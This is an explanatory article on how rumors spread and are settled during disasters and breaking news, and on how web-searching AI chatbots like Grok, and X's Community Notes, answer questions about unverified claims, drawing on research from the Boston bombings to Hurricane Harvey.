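# How AI Chatbots Handle Rumors and Unverified Claims During Disasters and Breaking News

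## Rumors, emergencies and chatbots that search the web

AI chatbots are programs that answer questions in ordinary language, and the best-known of them (ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok) can search the web before they answer. People can ask them about events still in progress, such as whether an earthquake has cracked a dam, who carried out a shooting, or whether an evacuation order still stands. In the first hours of a disaster, an attack, an accident or a war, there may be nobody who knows the answer, and the information that circulates is largely rumor. Scholars have studied rumor since the 1940s, and much of what they learned still applies.

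### Rumor and misinformation

A rumor is an unverified claim that is circulating, and it may turn out to be true, false or partly true. Misinformation is a false claim, whether or not the person spreading it means to deceive anyone. Disinformation is misinformation spread with the intent to deceive. A rumor that proves false was misinformation from the start, but nobody could confirm that when people most wanted to know.

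Researchers have defined rumors in different ways. In *Characterizing Online Rumoring Behavior Using Multi-Dimensional Signatures*, a 2015 study of Twitter after the Boston Marathon bombings, Maddock, Starbird and colleagues collect several competing definitions. One group of computer scientists counted a statement as a rumor only if it was unverifiable or deliberately false, a definition that partly prejudges whether the statement is true. The social psychologists DiFonzo and Bordia defined rumors as unverified statements that arise from danger or possible threat and help people make sense of it. Psychologists in this tradition often speak of "rumoring", something a group does when it has to make do with too little information.

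*Rumors Have Rules* (Spiro and Starbird, 2023) makes a practical case for the word "rumor". Emma Spiro and Kate Starbird study online rumors at the University of Washington, and during recent US elections their team tracked claims about voting while the claims were still spreading. The terms "misinformation" and "disinformation" repeatedly hindered that work, because calling a claim misinformation requires knowing that it is false, and calling it disinformation also requires knowing what somebody intended. "Rumor" requires neither, so an official can start dealing with a claim before anyone has established its truth or origin. An authority that calls something misinformation and later has to take it back also loses credibility that it will need for its next announcement. Spiro and Starbird's example is the theory that COVID-19 began with a laboratory leak, which they class as potentially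 valid.

In the slides *Returning to Rumoring*, Starbird adds that rumors can be informative. Someone who posts that a road is flooded may be the first person to have seen it.

Spiro and Starbird still find the older words apt for bad scientific papers and organized campaigns of deception. Their argument developed around elections, where officials usually know the facts about their own procedures. After an earthquake, officials may know as little as everyone else, so the case for a neutral word looks even stronger.

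### Two classic ideas

In the spring of 1954, people in Bellingham, Washington, noticed small pits in their car windshields. Some blamed teenagers with BB guns. People in nearby towns checked their own cars, found pits too, and suggested sand fleas, cosmic rays and fallout from the hydrogen bombs the US government was testing at Bikini Atoll. Within a week the reports had reached Seattle, 90 miles away. Drivers were seeing dings they had previously overlooked.

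Eight years earlier the psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman had proposed a "basic law of rumor" that fits the case well. The strength of a rumor, they held, grows with its importance to the listener multiplied by the ambiguity of the evidence. In symbols:

R ∝ i × a

Here R is the strength of the rumor, i its importance and a the ambiguity. Because the two factors are multiplied, there is no rumor if either is zero. People do not pass on an unclear story about something that means nothing to them, or trade rumors about a vital matter that everyone can check. Neither factor has units, so the formula is a rule of thumb rather than a physical law. It still shows that a warning, a news report or a chatbot's answer can help only by reducing the ambiguity, since none of them can make a wildfire matter less to the people in its path.

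The second idea comes from the sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani, who argued in 1966 that when timely official information is missing, informal communication surges as people piece together their own news. Spiro and Starbird extend this to official information that people distrust, since a statement they do not believe leaves them about as uninformed as before. The windshield scare faded quickly once scientists and local authorities had refuted the main theories. Spiro and Starbird credit high public trust in those authorities, though they caution that this explanation depends on accounts from the time being accurate.

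They built both ideas into the rumor threat framework, a checklist for judging how likely a rumor is to spread. The version in Starbird's slides has ten items. Two cover the setting (uncertainty and distrust of official sources). Six cover the rumor itself: how much it matters, how familiar its story is, whether it comes with photographs or first-person accounts, how strongly it affects people's emotions, how new it is, and whether bystanders can add to it. The last two are how central the people spreading the rumor are in the network and whether anyone is boosting it artificially. Starbird applies the list to the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill and rates uncertainty "extremely high", because for a long time nobody could say how much oil would leak and the first attempts to stop it failed.

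The list deliberately omits whether the rumor is true, so the framework helps an official decide which claims to deal with first but not what to say about them. When Spiro and Starbird described the framework, they had shown it to only a small number of election officials and had not yet evaluated any training based on it.

### Crisis informatics

Much of the newer research on emergency rumors belongs to crisis informatics, the study of how people and agencies produce, share and use information in emergencies, especially online. The information scientist Christine Hagar coined the name in the mid-2000s. Leysia Palen's group at the University of Colorado Boulder did much to establish the field soon after, as people in disasters began to post about them.

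Social networks gave these researchers a written record of who passed on what and when, which the rumor scholars of the 1940s never had. Maddock and colleagues gathered 10.6 million tweets from the week after the Boston bombings and could chart the volume of a single false story in ten-minute steps. But the bombs went off at 2:49 p.m. and the collection began at 5:25, so the first two and a half hours are missing. The team dropped two other rumors from the study because too much of their early spread was lost.

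### How a chatbot answers a question about today

A chatbot produces text using a language model, which is trained on a large body of writing up to a certain date, called the training cutoff. The model contains no information about later events. If someone asked it about an explosion that happened this morning, its answer could only be a guess based on what explosions are usually like.

Search fills the gap. Suppose that someone asks whether the smoke from a factory fire, now an hour old, is dangerous.

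1. The system turns the question into one or more search queries, perhaps adding the name of the town and the date.
2. It sends these to a web search engine, to a social network's own search, or to a database.
3. Results come back as links with extracts or whole pages, and the system places this text before the model together with the question.
4. The model composes an answer from that material and from what it learned in training, usually with links to some of the pages.

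Some systems go through the middle steps several times before answering. Engineers call the whole process retrieval-augmented generation and the search part retrieval.

A chatbot's accuracy on breaking news depends largely on whether its search finds the right page. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six commercial chatbots over 14 days in February 2026. They asked 2,100 questions, each drawn from a BBC News story of the same day and each with five possible answers. The best four systems got more than 90% right. When the researchers switched search off, accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%. Random guessing would score 20%, so a fair amount of the news can apparently be inferred from earlier events. In more than 70% of the errors, the system had found the wrong page or nothing relevant. When it found the right page, it almost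 always extracted the right answer.

These are strong results for news that was only hours old, but the question format raised the scores, which dropped by 16–17% on average when the chatbots had to answer in their own words. The BBC is also unusually easy to find on the web. The larger limitation is that BBC journalists had already published the answers to all 2,100 questions, so the study measured how well chatbots find established facts. The person asking about the smoke may want a fact that no one has established, in which case no web page has the right answer.

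### Where the answer appears

People use the same technology in quite different settings. In a private chat, such as in the ChatGPT app, one person asks a question, reads the answer and can ask a follow-up.

Grok also answers in public. It is part of the social network X, where users can tag it beneath a post to ask whether the post is true, and anyone who reads the thread sees the reply. People can quote or screenshot that reply, and it can turn up in later searches, so a mistake adds to the rumors the user was trying to check. When tsunami alerts went out around the Pacific on July 29, 2025, Grok wrongly told users that the alerts had been canceled (Beaty, 2025, *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications*).

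The AI summary above a page of search results is a different case, because the reader typed an ordinary search and may not have wanted a chatbot. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), Google withholds its summaries, called AI Overviews, from certain queries about breaking or developing stories and shows a row of news reports instead. Searches for the background to the same story can still bring up a summary. This distinction must be hard to maintain in an emergency, because a question such as whether tap water is safe to drink after an earthquake is usually background but becomes breaking news when an earthquake has just happened.

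### How many people use chatbots for news

The newest American figures come from the Pew Research Center, a polling organization that surveyed 5,166 US adults in late August 2026 (Atske, 2026, *News Platform Fact Sheet*). *Опрос* (РИА Новости, 2026), an article by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti on Pew's data for the year, reports that 15% of adults get news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% in 2025. Only 3% do so often, and 65% never do. An earlier Pew survey, from February, asked about uses of chatbots more generally, and 13% said they used them to get news (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*).

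The Reuters Institute found that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year. The share was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. The survey covered almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford. Simon (2026), in *AI is becoming an information gateway*, reports a share of 9% across six countries, up from 3% two years earlier.

In December 2025, Pew Research Center asked Americans where they typically go first for more information when news breaks, and only 1% named a chatbot (*Americans turn to news organizations, search engines and social media*). Their preferred news organization came first with 36%, followed by search engines with 28% and social media with 19%. With so few people turning to chatbots first, how chatbots handle breaking news may not matter much yet.

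Chatbots probably matter more than the 1% suggests. Many people who turn to a search engine will see an AI summary without looking for one, and 60% of US adults in Gottfried and colleagues' survey said they read such summaries. Some of those who turn to X will see Grok's replies. The 1% also covers only where people go first, and they may then check what they have read. Among people who use chatbots for news, a third told the Reuters Institute that they ask them to assess how reliable a source is. That use ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is weak, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low. This pattern is consistent with Shibutani's account of rumor.

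Simon reports that 72% of people who had used AI for news trusted what they got. Speed and ease were a main reason for using AI for 64%, while only 21% chose more reliable information. Across 27 markets in the Reuters Institute's survey, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, and 4% said they always or often clicked through to the original source. More than half of the chatbot users therefore relied on the chatbot's own words much of the time.

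### The question comes before the evidence

In an emergency, a chatbot has very little information to base its answer on. Importance and ambiguity are both high in the first hours, so by Allport and Postman's rule rumors are strongest then, and people have good reason to ask questions. Official information is late or incomplete, so a search returns mostly the informal talk that Shibutani described. The chatbot answers in seconds, although a rumor can take hours or days to confirm or disprove. An hour into the factory fire, the search may find only one neighbor's post about a chemical smell and a local news story based on that post, with nothing yet from the fire service.

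## How rumors arise, spread and are settled in an emergency

The neighbor's post about a chemical smell may become a rumor. Many emergency rumors begin with something that a person really saw or heard. On the evening of the 2013 Boston Marathon bombings, NBC News announced on Twitter that an eight-year-old spectator had died. About 45 minutes later, another user described the victim as a girl who had been running the race. Within minutes someone attached a photograph of a girl in a race, and the story spread quickly. Starbird, Maddock and colleagues (2014), in *Rumors, False Flags, and Digital Vigilantes*, counted 90,668 tweets that repeated the false story about the girl.

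During the hostage siege at a Sydney café in December 2014, a rumor spread that police were raiding homes in Lakemba, a mostly Muslim suburb. Police officers were in Lakemba, but apparently for a prearranged tour of the mosque, according to *How Information Snowballs* (Arif, Shanahan and colleagues, 2016). A few weeks later, flight-tracking websites picked up what looked like a hijack code from a WestJet airliner bound for Mexico. The likely cause was an instrument error on the ground, according to the University of Washington's *The Twittersphere does listen to the voice of reason sometimes* (2016).

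In all three cases, people drew a wrong conclusion from a real first observation. Anyone who checked only the observation (a child had died, officers were in Lakemba, the code was on the screen) would have found support for a false story.

### Two hours or fourteen

The most useful figures on what happens after a rumor starts come from *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media* (Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues, 2016). The research team, which included journalists, followed nine stories on Twitter in 2014 and 2015. Five were large events: the unrest in Ferguson, the shooting at Canada's parliament, the Sydney siege, the attack on the newspaper Charlie Hebdo in Paris, and the Germanwings plane crash in the Alps. The other four were single rumors, such as one about a secret Prince concert in Toronto.

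The journalists marked which of the most retweeted posts carried rumors. Once the facts had emerged, they recorded whether each rumor had proved true or false and, where they could, identified the tweet that settled it. They found 2,695 rumor threads, each consisting of a first post and all its replies. The team randomly chose 330 of these to study closely and paid online workers to label every tweet in them.

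Of the 330 threads, 159 proved true, 68 proved false and 103 remained unverified. The median true rumor took about 2 hours to settle, and the median false one took over 14. Zubiaga and colleagues suggest that false rumors take longer because it is harder to prove a negative. One clear photograph can confirm that a bridge has collapsed, but someone has to go and look to rule it out. A rumor about a future event, such as a secret concert tonight, is hard to refute until the time has passed.

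People were most eager to share a rumor while nobody knew whether it was true. Posts from this stage drew a burst of retweets in the first minutes, which faded in less than 20 minutes. Early posts supporting an unsettled rumor got by far the most retweets. Posts denying a rumor got the fewest, both before and after it was settled. None of the tweets that opened threads denied a false rumor before the tweet that settled it appeared.

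Before a rumor was settled, people replying also tended to support it whether it was true or false, with only slightly more support for true rumors. The size of that difference is hard to interpret because the team reports some negative scores, which its published formula cannot produce. Denials outnumbered support only after someone had debunked a false rumor.

False rumors came with at least as much evidence as true ones. Before the rumors were settled, 89% of the relevant tweets about the median false rumor offered evidence, such as a link, a picture or a quotation, compared with 85% for the median true rumor.

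### A rumor six hours old

These numbers allow a rough estimate of how much a rumor's age should count against it. Leave the 103 unverified threads aside for the moment. Of the other 227, 159 proved true, so a new rumor starts with a 70% chance of being true. Then assume that rumors settle the way radioactive atoms decay, with the same chance of settling in every hour that they remain open. Statisticians call this an exponential distribution. The number of open true rumors then halves every 2 hours and the number of open false ones every 14:

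P(true, if still open after t hours) = 159 × 2^(−t/2) ÷ [159 × 2^(−t/2) + 68 × 2^(−t/14)]

After six hours, the number of true rumors still open has halved three times, from 159 to about 20, while about 51 of the 68 false ones are still open. True rumors then make up about 28% of the 71 that remain.

| Hours since first post | True rumors still open | False rumors still open | Chance that an open rumor is true |
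|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 159 | 68 | 70% |
| 2 | 80 | 62 | 56% |
| 4 | 40 | 56 | 42% |
| 6 | 20 | 51 | 28% |
| 12 | 2 | 38 | 6% |

The chance that the rumor is true drops below 50% just before the third hour, although nobody has posted any new evidence against it. The lack of confirmation is evidence against the rumor, because someone would probably have confirmed a true one by then.

The calculation is an illustration, and its biggest weakness is that it leaves out unverified threads. The 28% chance applies only to rumors that someone eventually settles, and a person asking at hour six cannot know whether theirs is one of them. Including the 103 unverified threads, about 173 threads are open after six hours, and most of them will never settle. If all 103 were false, an open rumor would have an 11% chance of being true. If all were true, the chance would be 71%, and if they were true as often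 as the settled ones, it would be 53%. In each case, an open rumor is less likely to be true at six hours than when it was new, but the estimates vary widely.

The two medians are also less reliable than they look. The journalists found a settling tweet for only 129 of the 227 threads, and those 129 cover only 41 separate stories. The decay assumption fits the false rumors poorly, since many of them seem to have settled between 15 and 20 hours after the first post. If no false rumor settled in the first six hours, the 28% would become 23%. The data come from heavily shared Twitter posts in 2014 and 2015, when the platform and official press offices worked differently.

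### Can a crowd correct itself?

Early researchers hoped that ordinary users would settle rumors. *Twitter Under Crisis* (Mendoza, Poblete and Castillo, 2010) examined tweets about the magnitude 8.8 earthquake that hit Chile in February 2010. The researchers chose seven reports that proved true and seven rumors that proved false, then sorted the tweets about each by whether they affirmed, denied or questioned the claim. A later summary of the work, *Predicting information credibility in time-sensitive social media* (Castillo, Mendoza and Poblete, 2013), reports that more than 95% of the tweets about the true reports affirmed them. About half of the tweets about the false rumors were denials, and questions were also more common. The researchers hoped that software could use these denials and questions to identify false rumors automatically.

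Starbird and colleagues sorted the Boston tweets in much the same way and found far less correction. For the story of the girl runner, tweets repeating the falsehood outnumbered corrections by 44 to 1. For the claim that the US government had staged the bombing, the ratio was 18 to 1, and that rumor picked up again after police caught the surviving bomber. People corrected the runner story within about an hour of its peak, but they stopped while others were still passing it on.

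The third Boston rumor did the most obvious harm. Sunil Tripathi, a 22-year-old student, had been missing for a month when the FBI released grainy pictures of two suspects. A former classmate tweeted that Tripathi looked like one of them. For hours the idea attracted only one to three tweets a minute. Then users wrote that Boston police had named Tripathi over the radio. Police had not named him, and he had died weeks before the bombing. But between 2:40 and 3:00 a.m. the volume jumped from 40 tweets in ten minutes to 4,690, and some established news outlets spread the rumor too. The FBI named the real suspects at about 6:40 a.m.

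The ratio here was about 5 to 1, the lowest of the three, and corrections had begun to overtake the accusation before the FBI's announcement. *Crowdsourcing Reality* (2026), a WPSU radio interview with Starbird, presents the case as "participatory disinformation". The label fits badly if disinformation requires an intent to deceive, since the interview describes a crowd of people trying to help.

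Chile and Boston may have looked so different partly because of timing. The Chilean team counted tweets over four days, combining those written before and after the truth came out. Zubiaga and colleagues separated the two periods and found that denial takes over only afterward. If Chile was similar, many of the people denying rumors there were repeating what someone else had already established. Such a crowd helps spread a correction but is much less useful to someone who asks in the first hour. Zubiaga and colleagues also mention a study of the 2011 riots in England, where users corrected false rumors, but sometimes slowly.

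Early data suggested to Starbird that users quickly corrected one another, according to a profile on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's website. Her studies of crises between 2013 and 2015 changed her mind, because corrections were rare and usually came too late.

Users can also "correct" true claims. *The Power of the Crowd*, by Stöckel, Stöckli and colleagues, found in experiments on news comments that corrections from other users lowered belief in false news, but that mistaken corrections also lowered belief in true news. Participants seemed to give weight to whatever they had read last and showed little sign of careful reasoning. A skeptical reply during an emergency is therefore weak evidence unless it comes with a reason.

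### When officials deny a rumor

Official denials have worked better. After the earthquake in Japan on March 11, 2011, gas tanks exploded near the city of Urayasu, and people warned one another that chemically contaminated rain would fall. *Rumor Diffusion and Convergence during the 3.11 Earthquake* (Takayasu, Sato and colleagues, 2015) found a clear correction just 90 minutes after the first rumor tweet, but the rumor kept growing faster than the corrections. About 21 hours in, Urayasu's city hall tweeted to about 15,000 followers that the warnings had no scientific basis. Corrections multiplied, and the rumor tweets soon disappeared.

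An official account can spread a denial widely without a large following. In Sydney, the Australian Federal Police had 2,569 followers on Twitter when they denied the Lakemba raids at 12:50 p.m. Within a minute, Arif and colleagues report, denials rose from 3 a minute to 62. Users reposted the police tweet about 480 times, and the accounts that shared it had almost 1.9 million followers in total (counting people more than once if they followed several of these accounts).

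No one from WestJet's communications staff was on duty when the hijacking rumor broke on a Saturday afternoon. A member of the social media team noticed it at home after about 20 minutes. The airline was nearly certain that the code was an error, but security rules prevented it from contacting the crew during the final descent. It decided to deny the hijacking anyway and confirmed the denial five minutes later. The rumor had produced more than 27,000 tweets, but discussion of it declined quickly. WestJet later added to the prewritten messages that staff can post without a manager's approval.

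These cases are all successes, so we can't tell from them how often official denials fail. It is also unclear how much the police did to end the Sydney rumor. In Arif and colleagues' timeline, denials overtook affirmations at around 12:35, a quarter of an hour before the police posted, and some users were already calling the story untrue at noon. The police post clearly led to many more denials, but interest in the original claim may have been fading anyway.

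A drop in posts about a rumor also doesn't necessarily mean that fewer people believe it. Zubiaga and colleagues describe a study by Allport that measured belief directly. After the attack on Pearl Harbor, 69% of a group of students thought that American losses were greater than the government admitted. President Roosevelt then gave an address about the losses, and five days after the first survey, 46% of a similar group still thought so.

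The content of a denial also seems to matter. *A toolbox to deal with misinformation in disaster risk management* (Vicari, Komendatova and colleagues, 2025) reviews work on rumors about radioactive food in South Korea. In that work, refuting the rumors with facts reduced their spread more than flatly denying them or attacking their source.

Officials sometimes ignore rumors that turn out to be true. One of the seven true reports in the Chilean study was that a tsunami had hit the coastal towns of Iloca and Duao. Twitter users reported it quickly, but the authorities ignored it. Anyone who waited for official confirmation would have discounted a warning about one of the most destructive parts of the disaster.

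### News organizations on both sides

Journalists start, spread and end rumors. A radio talk show host reported the Lakemba raids, and at 11:48 a.m. Sky News Australia repeated the claim to its 146,022 followers. The British broadcaster ITV News tweeted that the Sydney gunman was wearing a backpack that could contain explosives, which fed a false rumor about suicide belts. But a radio station also reported, correctly, that its host Ray Hadley was on the phone with a possible hostage. People following the siege that day had little basis for trusting that report over the others.

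Zubiaga and colleagues ranked the accounts in their nine stories by the ratio of followers to accounts followed, and 38 of the 42 highest-ranking accounts belonged to news organizations. High-ranking accounts tended to support rumors whether or not the rumors later proved true, and they tended to sound certain and cite a source. Low-ranking accounts more often doubted rumors, whether true or false. A system that simply trusted prominent accounts would therefore have repeated their early mistakes, but trusting the doubters instead would have meant rejecting many true reports.

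The number of posts repeating a claim is a poor guide to whether it is true. Most of the tweets affirming the Lakemba raids came from five widely shared accounts, according to the University of Washington. A search might have returned fifty posts about the raids, most of which traced back to one radio host. The university's researchers blame much of the rumoring on "breaking news" accounts that look official but may not check their information as a newsroom would.

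Journalists also correct rumors. *Engage Early, Correct More* (Starbird, Dailey and colleagues, 2018) concludes that journalists engage early with false rumors in a crisis and correct them more than other users do. *Lies, Damn Lies, and Viral Content*, Silverman's 2015 report on newsrooms, argues that they could avoid many of these errors, since checking a claim before repeating it often takes minutes rather than hours. That may be optimistic in a disaster. WestJet needed a few minutes to learn whether hijackers had taken its own plane, and nobody outside the company could have found out sooner.

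### Immigration checks at hurricane shelters

A false rumor can keep people from reaching safety. Before Hurricane Harvey reached Texas in August 2017, a rumor spread that officials would check immigration status at evacuation shelters. A strict new state immigration law was about to take effect, so undocumented residents had reason to believe the rumor. Some might have stayed in flooding homes because they feared deportation.

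Hunt, Wang and Zhuang (2020), in *Misinformation debunking and cross-platform information sharing through Twitter*, collected 12,900 tweets about this rumor during Harvey and Hurricane Irma, which hit Florida two weeks later. On August 28 the city of Houston tweeted that it would not ask anyone at any shelter for papers. It posted a Spanish version two minutes later and a message in both languages the next day. The English tweet was retweeted 71,567 times.

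Government accounts dominated the correction of the rumor during Harvey. Nine of them received about 177,000 retweets for their denials, while 1,223 denials from unverified users received fewer than 1,800 in total. After the government denials, only eight new tweets spreading the rumor appeared in the data.

In Florida the rumor grew out of an official statement. The sheriff of Polk County announced that officers would check IDs at every shelter to keep out sex offenders, and that anyone with an arrest warrant would go to jail. The announcement was true, but many readers concluded that the checks were aimed at immigrants. Two days later, a post on the sheriff's account clarified that shelters were not turning away people without papers. Whether "they are checking IDs at the shelters" was true depended on what the speaker meant, so a verdict of just "true" or "false" would have misled some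 people.

The rumor lasted more than 18 days during Hurricane Harvey and just under 6 during Hurricane Irma. Hunt and colleagues think the corrections in Texas helped contain the rumor in Florida. That is possible, but a comparison of two storms in different states with different local officials is not enough to establish it.

The speed of the response is also open to dispute. First Draft's *Reflecting on the coverage of Hurricane Harvey* credits city governments and local newsrooms with posting corrections within hours, but Houston's famous tweet came almost six days after the earliest rumor tweet in the collection. The researchers searched only in English, so they probably missed much of the conversation among the people most at risk. Retweets also do not show whether frightened families went to a shelter.

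Late corrections also do little about posts already in circulation. Hunt and colleagues cite earlier work on false disaster rumors, which found that 78% to 97% of people who had spread one neither deleted nor clarified their tweets after seeing a correction. Those tweets stay online, where a search can find them.

The shelter rumor came back during Hurricane Dorian, according to KSL TV's *Count On Hurricanes To Spark Storms Of Online Misinformation*. The Associated Press asked the immigration agency about it again, and a spokesman said that the 2017 statement still held. Asking again was right because the rumor concerns a policy, which a government can change between storms.

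### Does falsehood outrun truth?

Researchers often make a stronger claim, that false news spreads faster than the truth. Hunt and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, which compared true and false stories on Twitter and found that the false ones traveled faster and reached more people. The study compared only stories that fact-checking organizations had ruled on. Fact-checkers tend to pick claims that look doubtful or are already spreading widely, and they seldom check an ordinary true report that a road has flooded, so the result may not hold for everything that people share in a disaster.

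In 2021 Juul and Ugander reanalyzed the same data and found that true and false stories spread differently almost entirely because the false ones grew larger. Among stories that reached the same number of people, most of the differences in depth and speed vanished. False stories still reached more people overall, but the finding weakens the case that they spread in a distinctive way that software could recognize early.

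The better evidence suggests that true rumors spread slightly more than false ones in the first hours of an emergency. In Zubiaga and colleagues' data, early posts supporting a rumor got more retweets if the rumor later proved true than if it proved false. The difference was modest but statistically significant. Castillo and colleagues report that most of the news on Twitter after the Chilean earthquake was true, and that they had more trouble finding false rumors to study than true reports. So rapid spread alone is not a good reason to call a new claim false.

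### What AI-generated video changes

Most of this evidence comes from before AI image generators, when people who wanted a picture for a false story had to find a real one. Pistorius (2026), in *From online rumors to participatory disinformation*, describes how Starbird's research has since widened from rumors to organized disinformation and propaganda. NPR (2026) reports that misinformation after disasters is growing, partly because AI software makes it easier to create and spread.

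Adding a picture to a rumor can make it spread again. In Boston, people were sharing a false story about a woman who had died just before her boyfriend could propose to her. Maddock and colleagues found that some users then attached a real news photograph of a man comforting an injured woman, and these versions drove a second burst of tweets. The Boston Globe had published the photograph with an accurate caption, so anyone who found the original could expose the story. A generated video of a collapsing bridge has no original to find, so refuting it requires showing that the bridge is still standing, which is slower.

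Easily made fakes could raise or lower the chance calculated earlier. If they meant that only half of new rumors were true, instead of 70%, a rumor still unsettled after six hours would have a 14% chance of being true, down from 28%. But people may also become slower to accept real footage. If 70% of new rumors were still true but the median true rumor took four hours to settle instead of two, the chance at six hours would rise from 28% to 53%, because more true rumors would still be unsettled by then.

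## What people ask chatbots during breaking events, and how soon they get an answer

Questions to ChatGPT and Gemini are private, so the best evidence on what people ask chatbots about the news comes from Grok's public exchanges on X. Three large studies of these exchanges cover posts of every kind, from football to war, and only a small part of them concern disasters.

### What users ask Grok

Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, took a random sample of Grok's replies from its first twelve weeks on X, March 7 to May 28, 2025. They matched each reply with the message that prompted it, which gave them 169,137 complete exchanges, over half in languages other than English. A language model sorted the messages by purpose, and two research assistants labeled 500 of them to check its accuracy.

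The largest group, 36.6%, asked for information, such as who appears in a picture. Another 17.8% asked Grok to verify something, 12.5% wanted support in a debate, and 9.9% wanted a joke. About four in five messages were replies to an existing post, so people mostly turned to Grok after seeing a claim.

*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) counted only fact-check requests, made in English to Grok and to Perplexity, another chatbot that answers on X, between February and September 2025. The February 2026 version of the paper reports 1,671,841 requests. The latest, a fifth version dated September 2026 and retitled *Fact-checking using AI*, reports 1,555,275. "Is this true?" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on X, according to the news site Indicator.

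In the newest of the three studies, *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected a random tenth of the replies from January and February 2026 that tagged Grok and contained a phrase such as "is this true" or "fact-check this". The sample contained 47,899 requests, which implies a total of about 8,000 a day for these phrases alone. *Who gets Grokked the most?* (Mantzarlis, 2026) puts all requests for fact-checks at tens of thousands a day. Wack and Warren then excluded posts that had since disappeared. They also excluded posts that were themselves replies, because Community Notes (X's volunteer correction system) rarely covers replies. This left 36,675 requests about 29,294 posts.

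Almost 90% of the requests that Grok answered were about whether a stated fact was true. Another 5% were about whether an image or video was genuine, and 4.6% were about whether someone had said the quoted words. The share for images is probably too low, because the search phrases leave out "is this real?", a natural question about a picture. They also leave out practical questions, such as which bridge is open during a flood, and none of the three studies counts how often people ask chatbots those.

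### How Community Notes works

All three teams compare Grok with Community Notes, which X launched as a pilot called Birdwatch in January 2021. Volunteers write short notes on posts and mark each post "potentially misleading" or "not misleading". Other volunteers rate the notes. A note needs at least five ratings before X will consider showing it, and its status locks after two weeks (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025, *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*).

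A simple majority is not enough. The raters who find a note helpful must include people who have usually disagreed about earlier notes. X publishes the program that does the scoring, and its core is a short equation:

predicted rating = μ + u + n + (f × g)

Here μ is the average rating, u is how generous this rater generally is, and n is how helpful the note is. The terms f and g place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which the program estimates from past ratings without asking anyone about their politics. If only one side likes a note, the product f × g accounts for their high ratings and n stays low, but if both sides like it, the product cannot explain the ratings, so n rises. X displays notes with a high enough n.

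This protects the system from one-sided campaigns, but it is slow and leaves most notes unpublished. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues studied about 1.8 million notes and found that only 11.5% reached agreement on publication. The notes X published appeared an average of 65.7 hours after the post.

### One minute or seven hours

Wack and Warren found that Grok's median reply in early 2026 came 59 seconds after the request. Community Notes volunteers wrote no note on 84.4% of the posts that users asked Grok about, and X displayed a note on only 3.3%. The median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok, though a tenth appeared within about 50 minutes. Only 55 of the 968 posts with a displayed note had one before somebody asked Grok.

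Volunteers wrote the first note a median of half an hour after the first request, so most of the delay came from the rating stage.

The data from spring 2025 show the whole sequence, counted from the moment the post appeared:

| Step | Median time after the post |
|---|---|
| A user asks Grok to verify the post | 6.0 hours |
| A user asks for a Community Note | 7.5 hours |
| A volunteer writes the first note | 10 hours |
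| X displays a note | 21 hours |

Each row covers only the posts that reached that stage, so the rows describe different groups of posts. Grok took a median of 2.7 minutes to answer at the time. The wait in the first row was long because users were slow to ask. They asked for jokes within minutes of a post, but the median request for verification came six hours later.

The median true rumor on Twitter took about 2 hours to resolve, and the median false one took over 14. By the rough estimate in the previous section, about three quarters of rumors are still unresolved after two hours and about half after six. So people who ask Grok about a rumor in the first few hours will usually get an answer before anyone has confirmed or debunked it.

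The estimate could be off in either direction. The six-hour figure covers every topic, and people near a fire may well ask sooner. But the time is measured from the post that the user questioned, which may repeat a rumor that somebody else settled the day before.

### Few people see the reply

The median Grok reply in Bobek and colleagues' sample had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. This limits both the harm a typical mistake can do and the good a typical correction can do. A few replies may still have had huge audiences, and those are the ones most likely to matter in a disaster.

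Bobek and colleagues see Grok as an early complement to crowdsourced correction. Grok provides context within minutes, and Community Notes may later add a verdict that people with different views accept. In 85.7% of the cases where X eventually displayed a note, someone had already asked Grok about the post. The number of requests about a post did not predict whether it later got a note that raters found helpful, which suggests that the two systems operate largely independently.

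Other researchers suspect that Grok is replacing Community Notes volunteers. According to Indicator, a working paper by Zhou and Hou projected Community Notes activity forward from the three months before Grok arrived on X. The actual numbers of requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the projection. Renault and colleagues also saw fewer notes and raised the possibility that Grok was replacing them, but did not claim to have shown it. Zhou and Hou's projection cannot separate Grok's effect from that of anything else that changed on X that spring.

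The number of notes has since recovered, but nobody has shown that human volunteers came back. Wack and Warren count about 810,000 notes written by volunteers and software together in 2025, and about 877,000 in the first nine months of 2026. X began admitting AI note writers in September 2025, and by January they had written roughly 18% of the notes that raters found helpful. If people stop writing notes because Grok has already answered, X loses a slower check that could catch Grok's mistakes.

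### Why X never confirms a true post

Suppose someone posts a genuine warning that a dam is failing, and other users call it a hoax. A volunteer can write a note confirming the warning, with a link to the dam's operator, but X will not show the note under the post, however many people rate it helpful.

Wack and Warren traced this to the scoring program. Two rules can make a note public, and both exclude any note that marks the post as "not misleading", so ordinary readers never see these notes, though raters can. Volunteers still wrote 2,981 of them on the questioned posts, over a quarter of all the notes there.

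X scored confirming notes, which say a post is not misleading, like any others until March 2022. It said it stopped because raters often dismissed them as unnecessary. It resumed scoring them later that year, but they still can't earn the "helpful" status a note needs to be displayed. X has said it plans to change this. Its original reason for stopping looks weak, because "not needed" appeared in only 11.2% of the unfavorable ratings of confirming notes in 2022, compared with 49.4% for notes that called a post misleading.

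A better argument for caution in the same data is that volunteers wrote almost as many confirming notes on posts that Grok judged false (1,037) as on posts it judged true (1,046). Raters also liked the confirming notes on the "false" posts slightly more. A mistaken confirmation during an emergency could do more damage than no note. X's test of agreement across viewpoints might filter out such mistakes, but nobody has checked whether it does.

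Professional fact-checkers rarely confirm claims either. Wack and Warren calculate that only 8% of verdicts across 39 organizations were "true". So when someone doubts an accurate post, a chatbot may be the only one of these services likely to confirm it.

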